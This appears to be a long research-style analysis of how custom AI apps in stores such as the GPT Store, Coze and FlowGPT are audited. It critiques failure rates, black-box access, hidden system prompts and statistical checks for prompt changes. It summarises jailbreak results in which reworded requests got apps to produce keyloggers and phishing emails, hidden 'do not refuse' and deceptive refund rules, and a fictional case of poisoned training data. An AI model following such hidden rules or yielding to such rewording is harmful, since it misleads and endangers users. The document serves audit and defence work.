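The highest failure rates come from Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*. They sent every GPT the same set of requests, covering seven threats. They report that over 95% of the GPTs lacked adequate protection and that 31.36% failed on all seven. One of the threats was revealing the system prompt, which OWASP would not treat as a serious failure in itself.

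The abstract gives the sample as 14,904 GPTs, but the results by category imply that about 4,648 were tested. The researchers tested only 200 GPTs in each of two categories, "Other" and "None". These categories appear to make up about 71% of the full sample but less than 9% of the tests. The percentages therefore describe GPTs in named categories, such as education and programming, much better than the store as a whole.

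Three studies tested whether GPTs would help with cybercrime or similar abuse, and their results have almost nothing in common:

| Study | GPTs | Requests | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The 50 most popular | Plain malicious tasks | 0% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Those found with hacking and coding keywords | Five plain requests written for each GPT | 7.4% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | About 4,648 across nine categories | A fixed request for a phishing email imitating a bank | 91.22% |
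| Zhang and colleagues | The same 50 | Malicious tasks, adversarial versions included | 92% |

Differences between the apps are unlikely to explain a range this wide, since Zhang and colleagues got both 0% and 92% from the same 50 apps. The choice and wording of the requests matter more. The GPTs that Ogundoyin and colleagues tested refused a plain request for a program that secretly records typing, but after the researchers reworded it, between 39% and 88% complied, depending on the category. Across the seven threats, one adversarial request succeeded with 96.51% of the GPTs, while another succeeded with at most 19.27% in any category.

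A failure rate therefore means little without the requests that produced it. Two stores can be compared fairly only if testers send the same requests to both and use the same judge, as Zhang and colleagues did.

The base model also makes Ogundoyin and colleagues' results harder to interpret. They sent the same requests to eight of OpenAI's own models, which were generally more secure than the custom GPTs but also failed on several threats. An app may therefore be among the 96.51% even if its developer did nothing wrong.

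Popularity seems to matter less than one might expect. Ogundoyin and colleagues found somewhat more failures among less popular GPTs, but the most popular ones also failed up to 99.25% of the time on some threats. Rodriguez and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of chats and compliance. These results are mildly reassuring because Zhang and colleagues tested only the top 50 GPTs. But neither study covered Coze, so the 13 apps that complied there may not represent its less popular ones.

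## What outside testing cannot establish

Suppose a tester asks the travel assistant for a room in fifty cities, and it recommends the same hotel chain first in 45 of them. The tester might want to make any of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The assistant can favour the chain | One conversation in which it does |
| It favours the chain in ordinary use | Many requests like those real customers send, under the same conditions |
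| Its developer told it to favour the chain | The instructions, or an admission or internal record from the developer |

The 45 answers prove that the assistant can favour the chain. They are also good evidence that it does so in ordinary use, if real customers ask for rooms in much the same way. Testers have to guess whether they do, because only the platform has the customers' conversations. Most published tests of store apps are better evidence of what apps can do than of what they usually do. Zhang and colleagues, for example, failed any app that lapsed once in three attempts.

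None of the 45 answers reveals what the developer wrote in the system prompt. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists this among the limits of black-box access, which lets an auditor send a system inputs and see its outputs but nothing else. The paper notes that under much of US law, culpability depends partly on intent. A store removing a harmful app may not care about intent, but a court often will. No test of the companion app in the Shanghai case could have shown what its developers wrote.

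### Several possible causes for one output

The travel assistant might favour the chain without any instruction to do so. The base model may have seen more text about that chain in training, a knowledge file may contain the chain's brochure, or the booking service may list partner hotels at the top of its results. The platform may also have added its own rule. Customers would see the same three hotels in every case.

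Comparing the assistant with its base model, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with GPTs, can narrow down the cause. If the base model has no preference for the chain, something the developer or the platform added is probably responsible. But the tester, unlike the developer, cannot remove the knowledge file or disconnect the booking service to see whether the preference disappears. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that black-box access prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately.

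Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe a fictional case in which a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. A regulator who sees only the outputs can show that the behaviour is systematic, but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what it was given to read. The firm, which has the system prompt, the logs and the document store, finds that a suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. Only the model's provider can trace the steering to poisoned training examples. Because the case is fictional, it does not show how often investigators would find such a clear answer. It shows that access to the instructions can help a developer too, since here the fault lay in the model.

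Hidden prompts also cause errors in tests meant to identify the base model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares the text of a service's answers with answers from a reference copy of the model it claims to use. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts to five models without changing the models, the method wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time, and another text-based test did so 53% of the time.

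The AgentProv test ignores the text of a model's replies. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one the model picks. After 50 attempts at each of 20 such choices, it distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, and it wrongly reported a different model in only 7% of the comparisons with an added prompt. If the text has changed but the choice of tools has not, a hidden prompt is a likely explanation. The test would help an auditor of an API more than an auditor of a store app, because users of store apps normally cannot supply their own tools. It also does not reveal the hidden prompt's content.

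### Instructions that rarely apply

Suppose the travel assistant's instructions also contain this line: "If a customer says the partner chain overcharged them, tell them refunds are impossible." The statement is false, but the assistant makes it only when someone raises the subject. If a randomly chosen test request triggers the rule with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is:

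(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one request in a thousand triggers the rule, the chance that 300 tests all miss it is:

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

For a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, the tester needs:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995 tests

| Requests that trigger the rule | Chance that 300 tests all miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of triggering it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 2,995 |
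| 1 in 100 | 5% | 299 |
| 1 in 20 | Almost zero | 59 |

If 300 tests find no faults, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any visible fault that affects more than about 1% of requests like those tested. But the tests could miss a rule that applies to one request in a thousand. If the assistant handles 100,000 requests a month, such a rule would affect about 100 of them.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the model always obeys the rule and that the tester always notices. If a triggered rule produces a recognisable false answer only half the time, the tester needs about 5,990 tests. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but 300 rewordings of one question about Lisbon are closer to a single test. Some tests can never trigger certain rules. For the rule about customers who ask twice, *p* is zero in any test that consists of one message.

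Targeted tests work by raising *p*. A tester who suspects that the assistant handles complaints badly could send only complaints. If one complaint in twenty concerns overcharging by the partner chain, 59 tests are enough. Someone who has read the instructions can write a request that meets the condition exactly. Five attempts then give a 97% chance of detecting the behavior, even if the model follows the instruction only half the time.

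Testers who can't see the system prompt have to choose what to test based on app descriptions, users' complaints and the published prompts of similar apps. Casper and colleagues note that black-box auditors must rely on rules of thumb to decide which inputs are relevant, so their results depend on what they thought to ask. These clues work reasonably well for predictable problems, such as a homework app that writes whole essays, but help much less with a rule that nobody would guess, such as Poke's instruction about alerts.

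The same request can also get different answers by chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some requests produce harmful answers only after 10,000 or more attempts. Repeating such a request ten times would almost certainly miss the problem. The paper proposes a way to estimate the probability of these answers with fewer attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst results from a small test to predict what will happen with up to a thousand times as many requests. Both methods could make behavioural tests much more informative about rare model failures. They would probably help less with the refund rule, because a request that narrowly misses the rule's condition may give no sign that the rule exists.

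### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access for a rigorous audit. Auditors with black-box access can show that a failure exists by producing one, but no finite number of queries can guarantee that a system has no failures unless the auditors make further assumptions. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. They recommend white-box access, which includes the model's weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

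Much of this argument concerns the weights, which let auditors compute stronger attacks or retrain the model to look for dormant abilities. Auditors don't need the weights to find the line about the partner chain. The case for outside-the-box access is the part most relevant to system prompts. Such access helps auditors design tests, gives them clues to possible problems and lets them trace a fault to a decision. A system prompt offers all of these benefits, may be only a page long, and can be shared without exposing the model itself.

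The usual labels for an auditor's level of access do not make clear whether it includes the system prompt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count system prompts as grey-box evidence, which lies between black-box and white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "grey-box access" to mean a partial view of the model's operation, such as its chain of thought or the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. A company could therefore promise grey-box access and still withhold the system prompt.

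Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit because the same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, whereas a test examines the one actually deployed. Prompts don't fully determine behavior either, since the improved prompts in Zhang and colleagues' paired experiment had very different effects on different platforms and models. Black-box tests also protect trade secrets, and auditors can use the same procedure on many systems.

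Outside tests may not show how a system behaves in practice. Meta AI, for example, could draw on personal data that a new test account lacks. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they call the results of such tests "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behaviour. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests, and concludes that no single party has a complete view.

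Cen and Alur's comparison of an audit to a statistical test with a legal presumption is more useful for deciding about access. Suppose the law presumes that the travel assistant treats customers honestly, and an auditor has to prove otherwise. After 300 clean tests, the presumption stands. If the developer instead has to prove that no hidden rule misleads customers, the same 300 tests are plainly too few, and the developer's easiest way to make progress is to show the auditor the instructions.

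Later proposals mostly call for more access when the stakes are higher. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats black-box access as the minimum and says that high-stakes questions may need more. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. Both papers concern the most capable models rather than store apps. A new system prompt could easily count as a minor update, yet modified prompts caused three incidents with the chatbot Grok on X in 2025, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026).

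### Why reading the prompt is not enough either

Auditors have good reason to care less about the text of the system prompt. A customer who overpays for a hotel loses the same amount whether the cause was an instruction in the prompt or the model's training. An auditor who reads a harmless prompt and stops there could approve an app that overcharges people.

According to Neumann and colleagues, attempts to govern AI through prompts assume that the text reveals what the developer wants the system to do and that the system will do it. Their review gives particular reason to doubt the second assumption. For instance, several of the studies they cite suggest that models follow values built in by their makers, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values defined by users. Neumann and colleagues warn that rules about prompts may create a "false sense of control".

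The prompt's text is usually better evidence of intent, though it can also mislead. Some developers use software to write or optimise their prompts, so they may never have read a line that looks damning. Neumann and colleagues cite research in which such prompts were hard to interpret or very unlike anything a person would write.

These objections are convincing against an audit that consists only of reading the prompt. But an auditor who wants to show that an instruction caused the harm still needs an accurate copy of the prompt, because the best way to show this is to run the app with and without the instruction.

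### Checking that a disclosed prompt is the one in use

A developer might give an auditor an old prompt, or one with an embarrassing line removed. In 2025, Levin and colleagues proposed a statistical test called Prompt Detective, which can check a service's prompt against a known one. They designed it to detect unauthorised use of a company's prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe the method and adapt it to look for ideological bias. An auditor could use it like this:

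1. Build a reference app from the disclosed prompt and the same base model.
2. Put the same questions to both apps, several times each.
3. Convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, average the lists for each app, and measure the similarity of the two averages.
4. For each question, mix the two apps' answers, split them at random into two equal groups, and measure the similarity again.
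5. Repeat the random split many times and count how often it gives a similarity as low as the real one.

The result is a p-value:

p-value = random splits with a similarity at or below the real figure ÷ all random splits

If the two prompts are the same, the labels on the answers should not matter, and many random splits of the answers will look like the real split. A p-value below 0.05 indicates that the prompts differ. Any other result means only that the test found too little evidence of a difference.

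Kröger and Barkett tested whether the method could detect a change in a system prompt from the answers to a few general questions. They added religious views to short prompts, then belief in a conspiracy theory with an instruction not to mention it. They also gave Grok 4's long public prompt a conservative Christian slant. Across all experiments, the method detected 444 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where nothing had changed. However, the changes affected the model's whole outlook, and the Grok experiment used only one altered prompt.

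An auditor would need both apps to use the same base model, settings, knowledge files and tools. Otherwise the test may detect a difference in one of these instead of in the system prompts. Kröger and Barkett report Levin and colleagues' finding that even typing errors in a prompt can shift the answers enough for the test to detect.

If the developer deleted the refund rule from the disclosed copy, the two apps would behave almost identically unless a test question mentioned overcharging. The test might still detect a small side effect of the missing line, but the auditor could not tell whether the cause was a missing rule or a corrected typo.

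Even a correct copy of a hidden prompt may become outdated. Neumann and colleagues note that companies can change prompts quickly and often do so to fix a problem. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine labeled their model versions, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that the company was serving the same system it had evaluated. A company can also revise a system prompt or filter without changing the model's label. Abraham and Bucknall could not measure how often this happens because they could not see the prompts.

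An auditor could repeat the statistical test every week, but false alarms would accumulate. With a 5% chance of one each time, the chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more real changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* offers a cheaper method, which searches for inputs on which a model is almost evenly balanced between two outputs, so that a tiny change to the model alters the result. In tests on slightly altered models, it cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest black-box method. This kind of monitoring can detect a change but cannot identify what changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that Lambda and Nebius AI both said they could not share details when asked about suspected changes.

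Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for a verifiable, dated record that links each observed behaviour to the exact model, configuration and documents behind it. Existing proposals cover only part of this. *AEX* (2026) describes signed records that connect a request to its answer, but they do not prove that there was no hidden prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let a company prove mathematically that it ran the model it named, while keeping the system prompt secret. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer. It would show which model answered the customer who complained of overcharging, but an auditor would still need the prompt to find the refund rule.

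## How missing instructions change reported risk rates

Hou and colleagues end their audit with a table comparing the security of the six stores. Coze and Cici score 0.00%, the best possible result, in every column. But the researchers had no instructions from Cici, and had them for at most 1,491 of the 51,918 apps they collected from Coze.

The column for "malicious intent" shows how often both of the study's detectors flagged an app's instructions as harmful:

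| Store | Published rate | Apps flagged | Apps with instructions | Apps collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 3.19% | 733 | 22,961 | 663,119 |
| FlowGPT | 54.28% | 13,562 | 24,983 | 34,345 |
| Poe | 20.32% | 1,232 | 6,063 | 16,544 |
| Character.AI | 25.78% | 469 | 1,819 | 7,050 |
| Coze | 0.00% | 0 | 1,491 | 51,918 |
| Cici | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 13,060 |
| All six | 27.91% | 15,996 | 57,317 | 786,036 |

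The paper gives the number of flagged apps for FlowGPT and Character.AI. The numbers for the GPT Store and Poe follow from the published rates, and all four add up to the paper's total of 15,996.

### Three columns, three denominators

A footnote to the table describes the percentages as shares of all the apps collected from each store. The accompanying text contradicts this, and the text is right. Its example is FlowGPT:

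13,562 flagged ÷ 24,983 with instructions = 54.28%

Dividing by all 34,345 FlowGPT apps would give 39.49%. The error matters much more for the GPT Store. A reader who believes the footnote will conclude that about 21,000 GPTs there have harmful instructions, but the researchers flagged only 733.

The "abusive potential" column uses a different denominator. Its rates are 30.40% for the GPT Store, 33.59% for FlowGPT and 52.85% for Poe. Multiplying these rates by the number of apps whose descriptions the researchers compared with their instructions gives 3,719, 8,329 and 3,098 apps. These add up to 15,146, the number of misleading descriptions in the 2024 version of the paper. The column therefore covers only mismatched descriptions and leaves out apps that collect undeclared data, although Hou and colleagues define abusive potential to include them.

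The third column, "backdoors", gives the share of apps that carried out a harmful task on request. Its denominator is probably the 31,494 apps that at least one detector had flagged. The study found 616 apps with backdoors, which is 1.96% of those flagged and within the range of 1.65% to 3.68% for the four stores that had any. If the denominator were the apps with instructions, the rates would imply about 1,070 apps with backdoors. The three percentages in Poe's row (52.85%, 20.32% and 2.60%) are therefore shares of different groups of apps.

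### Zeros without a test

Cici's rate is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, but the table shows it as 0.00%. Hou and colleagues acknowledge in the text that they excluded Cici from several steps because its apps lacked detailed instructions, and that this shortage also affected Coze's results. They attribute part of Character.AI's high rate to having found its apps by searching for toxic keywords. They also say they could not thoroughly assess platforms that withheld instructions. These caveats are correct, but people are more likely to copy a table than the discussion around it.

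The Coze figure would be surprising even if every Coze app were harmless. On their own, the study's model wrongly flagged 12.43% of harmless texts and its word list 14.29%. If those errors are independent, the share of harmless texts that both wrongly flag is:

0.1243 × 0.1429 ≈ 1.8%

That would be about 26 of Coze's 1,491 apps, and more if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes. Coze's public instructions may be unusually bland because the platform helps developers generate them automatically, which Hou and colleagues say improves security. Or the detectors may never have processed these texts. The paper does not give enough detail to tell which explanation is right, so it is safest to say that the researchers scanned at most 1,491.

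Character.AI had a zero too, until the researchers ran the missing check. Hou and colleagues gave it 0.00% for abusive potential in July 2024, and 16.17% in the later version. The collection of apps was the same. In 2024 they compared descriptions with instructions for 42,892 apps from FlowGPT, the GPT Store and Poe, and for none from Character.AI, although they already had 1,819 sets of instructions from there. The later version adds 1,657 Character.AI apps to the comparison, and the number of misleading descriptions rises by 268:

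268 ÷ 1,657 = 16.17%

The original 0.00% meant only that nobody had checked the apps. Coze's 0.00% in the same column still means that, because neither version compared any Coze apps. The paper's overall count of apps with abusive potential also stayed at 16,376 in the corrected version, although the 268 additional apps should have raised it to 16,644.

### The lowest and highest possible rates

An auditor who cannot read every app can still calculate the lowest and highest rates that fit the evidence. The lowest counts every unread app as harmless, and the highest counts every unread app as malicious:

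lowest rate = flagged ÷ collected

highest rate = (flagged + unread) ÷ collected

| Store | Unread apps | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 640,158 | 0.1% | 96.6% |
| FlowGPT | 9,362 | 39.5% | 66.7% |
| Poe | 10,481 | 7.4% | 70.8% |
| Character.AI | 5,231 | 6.7% | 80.9% |
| Coze | 50,427 | 0% | 97.1% |
| Cici | 13,060 | 0% | 100% |
| All six | 728,719 | 2.0% | 94.7% |

The gap between the two rates always equals the share of unread apps. It shows how much the published 3.19% depends on an assumption about apps that the researchers never read, although 96.6% is not a believable estimate of the share of GPTs that are malicious.

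Even with such wide ranges, FlowGPT almost certainly has a higher share of flagged apps than the GPT Store, partly because it permits adult material. FlowGPT's rate is at least 39.5%. For the GPT Store to match it, the detectors would have to flag 41% of the GPTs whose instructions are missing, nearly thirteen times their rate for the GPTs with instructions. That is arithmetically possible but very unlikely. There is no similar argument for ranking Coze against the GPT Store.

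An auditor who wants a narrower range has to assume something about the unread apps. If the rate among unread GPTs is between half and twice the rate among the others, the GPT Store's overall rate is between 1.7% and 6.3%. Reporting this range is reasonable as long as the assumption appears next to it. The method does not work for Coze because the rate among the apps that were read is zero, so any multiple of it is also zero.

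All of these ranges also assume that the detectors' verdicts are correct, which is a poor assumption where few apps are harmful. If both detectors wrongly flag 1.8% of harmless texts, they would flag about 400 harmless GPTs, more than half of the 733 flagged. Correcting for this would reduce the GPT Store's rate from 3.19% to about 1.5% but barely change FlowGPT's. The researchers checked 374 results by hand and found 92.51% correct, but this reveals little about the detectors' accuracy on GPTs. FlowGPT supplied 85% of the flagged apps, and a random sample of 374 flagged apps would include only about 17 GPTs.

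The same calculation is useful for other studies of published prompts. For example, 43.41% of AgentBuilder prompts set no limits, but that figure covers only about half of the AgentBuilder apps that Zhang and colleagues collected. The share for all of those apps could be anywhere from 21.4% to 72.1%.

The ranges apply only to the apps in each collection. Hou and colleagues put the GPT Store at more than three million apps, over four times as many as they examined. Zhang and colleagues had collected 187,115 Coze apps by the end of September 2024, and the 1,491 sets of instructions would cover less than 1% of them.

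### From 27.91% to 5.7%

Hou and colleagues cite the pooled rate of 27.91% as a sign that the stores' current defences are insufficient. The rate is correct for the 57,317 apps with instructions but a poor guide to the stores as a whole, because FlowGPT supplied 44% of those apps and only 4% of the full collection.

A fairer average weights each store by the number of apps collected from it:

weighted rate = (store 1 apps × store 1 rate + … + store 6 apps × store 6 rate) ÷ all apps

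| Store | Apps collected | Rate | Estimated malicious apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 3.19% | 21,169 |
| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 54.28% | 18,644 |
| Poe | 16,544 | 20.32% | 3,362 |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 25.78% | 1,818 |
| Coze | 51,918 | 0.00% | 0 |
| Cici | 13,060 | Counted as zero | 0 |
| All six | 786,036 | 5.7% | 44,993 |

The result is about a fifth of the published figure. It assumes that the apps with instructions are typical of their store, and it counts Cici as zero because no better estimate is available. The choice for Cici makes little difference, since leaving it out gives 5.8% and giving it the same rate as Character.AI, which also hosts mainly fictional characters, gives 6.2%.

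The GPT Store affects the weighted rate much more because it has 84% of the apps. If 10% of the GPTs with unread instructions were malicious, the weighted rate would be 11.3%. The 5.7% figure is a better estimate than 27.91% of how common malicious apps are in the collection, but it still depends mainly on the GPTs with unread instructions.

Both figures also count every app equally, regardless of how much people use it. On Character.AI, 54.58% of the 469 flagged apps had more than 5,000 interactions, and one had nearly 32 million. Weighting apps by use would better reflect the risk to users, and a few popular apps could then outweigh thousands of abandoned ones.

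### Why the unread apps may be different

The rate of 3.19% may be biased because neither developers nor researchers randomly selected the 22,961 GPTs with instructions. Low coverage alone would not be a problem. With a random sample of that size, the rate would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, and with a random sample of only 1,000, the margin would be about 1.1 points.

If most developers hide instructions because customers would object to them, the apps whose instructions auditors can't read are probably riskier than the others. But if most are protecting their work from copying, those apps could be less risky on average, since a company that has spent months on the prompt for a maths tutor may also have made the tutor safer than most.

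Developers with harmful instructions don't always hide them. One FlowGPT app, "my personal AI assistant", is described as "the most secure AI source". Its developer published the instructions, which contain complete code for spreading viruses.

Hou and colleagues infer that the apps without public instructions include many undetected malicious ones. Their one example is a FlowGPT app that wrote malicious code on request. A single example doesn't show how common such apps are, and an auditor would probably have suspected this one from its name, "DarkGPT Official Edition", without seeing its instructions.

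FlowGPT's label for adult material offers better evidence, because Hou and colleagues report how many of the labelled apps had public instructions. The figures for the other apps follow by subtraction, if the researchers flagged both groups by the same rule:

| FlowGPT apps | Collected | With public instructions | Flagged among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as adult | 16,845 | 11,462 (68.0%) | 77.9% |
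| Not marked | 17,500 | 13,521 (77.3%) | 34.3% |

On FlowGPT, developers of adult apps were less likely to publish their instructions, and the detectors flagged adult apps more than twice as often as other apps. FlowGPT's published rate of 54.28% is therefore slightly too low, at least on this account. Applying each group's rate to all of its apps gives 55.7%. This corrects only for whether an app is adult, the one difference that developers had to declare. Within each group, the apps with hidden instructions could still be more or less risky than the others.

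Most GPT Store apps whose system prompts went unread are ones that Hou's team never queried. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied the 10,000 most popular GPTs and found that nearly 90% of their system prompts were easy to obtain. The published rate probably depends more on how Hou's team chose which GPTs to query than on developers' secrecy, and the team does not explain that choice in its paper.

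The GPTs with instructions may have been unusual. About 95% of all GPTs in the collection had a description, yet the researchers compared descriptions with instructions for only 12,234 of the 22,961 GPTs with instructions (53%). If the other 10,727 had no description, the GPTs with instructions were a very unusual selection. But the researchers may have excluded some for other reasons, as they must have done on Character.AI, where every app had a description but the comparison included only 1,657 of the 1,819 with instructions.

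Prolific developers add to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues found 19 developers with more than 1,000 GPTs each. One had 8,530, over eleven times the number of GPTs that the six-store study flagged. If such a developer used the same harmful template for all of its GPTs, the store's reported risk rate would depend heavily on whether the researchers happened to query that developer's apps.

The direction of the bias in reported risk rates is unknown for every store. FlowGPT's adult label suggests that its rate is slightly too low, and the detectors' errors suggest that the GPT Store's rate is too high, but neither is much evidence about the apps whose prompts remain unread.

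### Coze's zero and the 13 apps that complied

Zhang and colleagues sent plainly worded malicious requests to 50 popular Coze apps, and 13 (26%) complied. This result and the 0.00% could both be correct, because they differ in three ways.

The 0.00% for malicious intent comes from searching written instructions for harmful content, while the 26% comes from asking apps to do something harmful. A rule such as "do not refuse any user request", which Zhang and colleagues suspect in these apps, contains no violence, hatred or sexual material, so the detectors would probably have passed it. An app with this rule could count as clean in one study and as a failure in the other.

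The samples probably overlap little, because the 0.00% comes from apps with public instructions and the most popular apps typically keep theirs hidden. Popular apps are a reasonable choice for studying users' risk, but 13 out of 50 is not an estimate for all of Coze.

Hou and colleagues released their results in July 2024, while Zhang and colleagues collected Coze apps until 29 September 2024, when the store was growing rapidly, and tested them after that. Judging by the models it lists, the later study also seems to have used the mainland Chinese version of the store, while the earlier one combined that version with the global one. A different base model could change how apps respond to a malicious request even if their instructions stayed the same.

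The "backdoors" column is a closer match, because it too records whether apps carried out harmful tasks on plain requests, with up to three attempts at each. Even here, the two studies disagree sharply about Coze, which has the lowest rate in one and the highest in the other:

| Store | Hou and colleagues: apps with "backdoors" | Zhang and colleagues: popular apps that complied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 1.65% | 0 of 50 |
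| Poe | 2.60% | 4 of 50 |
| Coze | 0.00% | 13 of 50 |

Differences in the requests may account for some of this, but the selection of apps is a more obvious reason. The six-store test covered only apps that a detector had already flagged, and because so few instructions were available from Coze, hardly any of its apps were tested. Zhang and colleagues chose apps by popularity, so hidden instructions did not keep an app out of their test.

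An auditor deciding which store to examine next should give the 13 apps much more weight than the zero result, because they are direct evidence that some widely used Coze apps will carry out malicious tasks for anyone who asks. The zero result is at best evidence about a small group of apps whose developers had nothing to hide or did not mind others seeing their instructions.

### Knowledge files and flagged domains

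Hou and colleagues report malicious content in 198 (35.42%) of the 559 CSV knowledge files they could download. The rate across all 192,714 files could be anywhere from 0.1% to 99.8%, depending on how many of the unexamined files are malicious.

These files were not a random selection, since a table of data differs from a manual or a contract. The researchers scanned them with VirusTotal and with the word list they had used on instructions, which flags a text that contains two listed words. This list can easily flag a long table by mistake, because the table has many chances to contain two such words. If one row in a thousand includes a word such as "love" or "fight", a harmless table with 2,000 rows would have a listed word in at least two of them about 59% of the time.

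The paper presents the 35.42% as showing that knowledge files could carry malware, but it does not separate the word list's results from VirusTotal's. A file with two violent words in it, such as a spreadsheet of film titles, is not necessarily malware, so the number of files VirusTotal flagged would have been more useful.

The other figure concerns developers who use a web domain as their name. VirusTotal marked 677 of these domains as malicious or suspicious, and their owners had published 4,264 apps. Hou and colleagues found malicious intent in 106 of those apps (2.49%) and concluded that a domain's reputation does not reliably indicate an app's security.

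That conclusion depends on a number the paper does not give. The researchers detected malicious intent by reading instructions, and they do not report how many of the 4,264 apps had any. Nearly all the domains belonged to GPT Store developers. If the researchers had instructions for the usual 3.46% of these apps, they could have tested only about 148:

4,264 × 3.46% ≈ 148

106 ÷ 148 ≈ 72%

A rate of 72% would make a flagged domain a strong warning sign, since the rate for all GPTs with instructions is 3.19%. The rate for flagged domains would fall to 3.19% only if the researchers had read the instructions of about 3,320 of the 4,264 apps, or 78%. Across the whole store, they read the instructions of 3.46% of apps.

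The 72% is not a reliable estimate either. The researchers may have questioned some of these developers' apps more thoroughly than others, or one developer may have published dozens of nearly identical apps. The three domains with the most malicious marks had no flagged apps, though perhaps none of their apps had readable instructions. One additional count would resolve most of this uncertainty. Even without it, the published evidence gives no good reason to dismiss domain checks and may well support them.

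### What a report should state

A reader can avoid most of these problems if the researchers publish a few more numbers with each rate:

- **Coverage for each check and store.** The six-store study could search 3.46% of its GPTs for harmful instructions, but could compare descriptions with instructions for only 1.8%. A single coverage figure for the whole study would hide the difference.
- **The denominator, as a count.** "733 of 22,961 GPTs with instructions" is hard to misread. Percentages alone are a problem elsewhere too. Zhang and colleagues report that 7,458 AgentBuilder apps, or 65.89%, had no plugins, knowledge bases or workflows. Those numbers imply a total of about 11,319 apps, half of the 22,638 they collected.
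- **"Not tested" instead of zero.** A zero should mean that researchers ran the check and found nothing. If they ran it on only some of the apps, the number belongs beside the zero.
- **The lowest and highest possible rates.** These need only the number of flagged, unread and collected apps. Any narrower estimate should come with the assumption behind it.
- **How the researchers chose the apps they read, and when.** Without this, nobody can judge whether the apps with instructions are likely to resemble the rest.

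Under these rules, Cici's entry for malicious intent would read "not tested (no instructions available for 13,060 apps)". Coze's would read "0 flagged among at most 1,491 apps with public instructions, out of 51,918 collected; possible range 0% to 97.1%".

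## Giving auditors access: surveys, rules and proposals

Careful reporting shows how much of a store an audit missed, but an auditor needs the system prompts to fill the gap. Questioning apps one by one is slow, and platforms can block it. Developers or platforms could instead let someone read the prompts. A few companies already do this for their own products, and a few governments ask for it in narrow circumstances.

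### What users say they want

Lin and colleagues support their call for audits with a survey in which nearly 90% of users wanted more openness about system prompts. For that survey, reported in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) explained system prompts to 109 people using real examples from Anthropic and xAI, then asked about benefits, risks and disclosure. Two of the three also worked on the review of prompt governance.

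Of the 109 participants, 74 (67.9%) definitely wanted some transparency, 23 (21.1%) said it depended on the situation, and 12 (11%) did not want it. The "nearly 90%" combines the first two groups. Those who said it depended mentioned medical, legal and financial advice, and innocent requests that the AI refuses for no clear reason.

In Lin and colleagues' survey, trust was the most common reason users gave for wanting transparency, ticked by about 74%. Lin and colleagues report that over 70% of users identified it as the central reason, but participants could tick up to ten reasons and ticked five on average, so the survey does not show that trust was anyone's main reason.

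The sample was small, and about 44% of participants used AI at least daily. Only 11.9% had not known that system prompts exist. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the majority in favor of openness is probably real, at least among regular users.

It is less clear what kind of openness they want. The complete prompt was the most popular format, at only 27.0%, followed by a summary at 22.8%. The paper calls these shares of participants, but they are probably shares of choices, because people chose a format separately for several moments, such as first use and system updates. Most participants also accepted some reasons for secrecy, with 72.5% considering security risks a valid objection and 57% saying the same of potential misuse.

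The survey questions were about what users would see for themselves, so the results support publishing prompts more directly than they support Lin and colleagues' own proposal, which would show the prompt to an auditor but not to users.

### Whether a prompt can be audited

The governance review by Neumann and colleagues treats auditability as one of eight goals that researchers have for system prompts. Some of the papers it covers propose standard evaluation methods, expert oversight, or records that link a prompt to the decisions behind it. Others describe obstacles, such as instructions that may fail on a different model or after a small change of wording. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a result from one app holds for another. Frequent revisions can also make it hard to tell which version of a prompt was active on a particular day.

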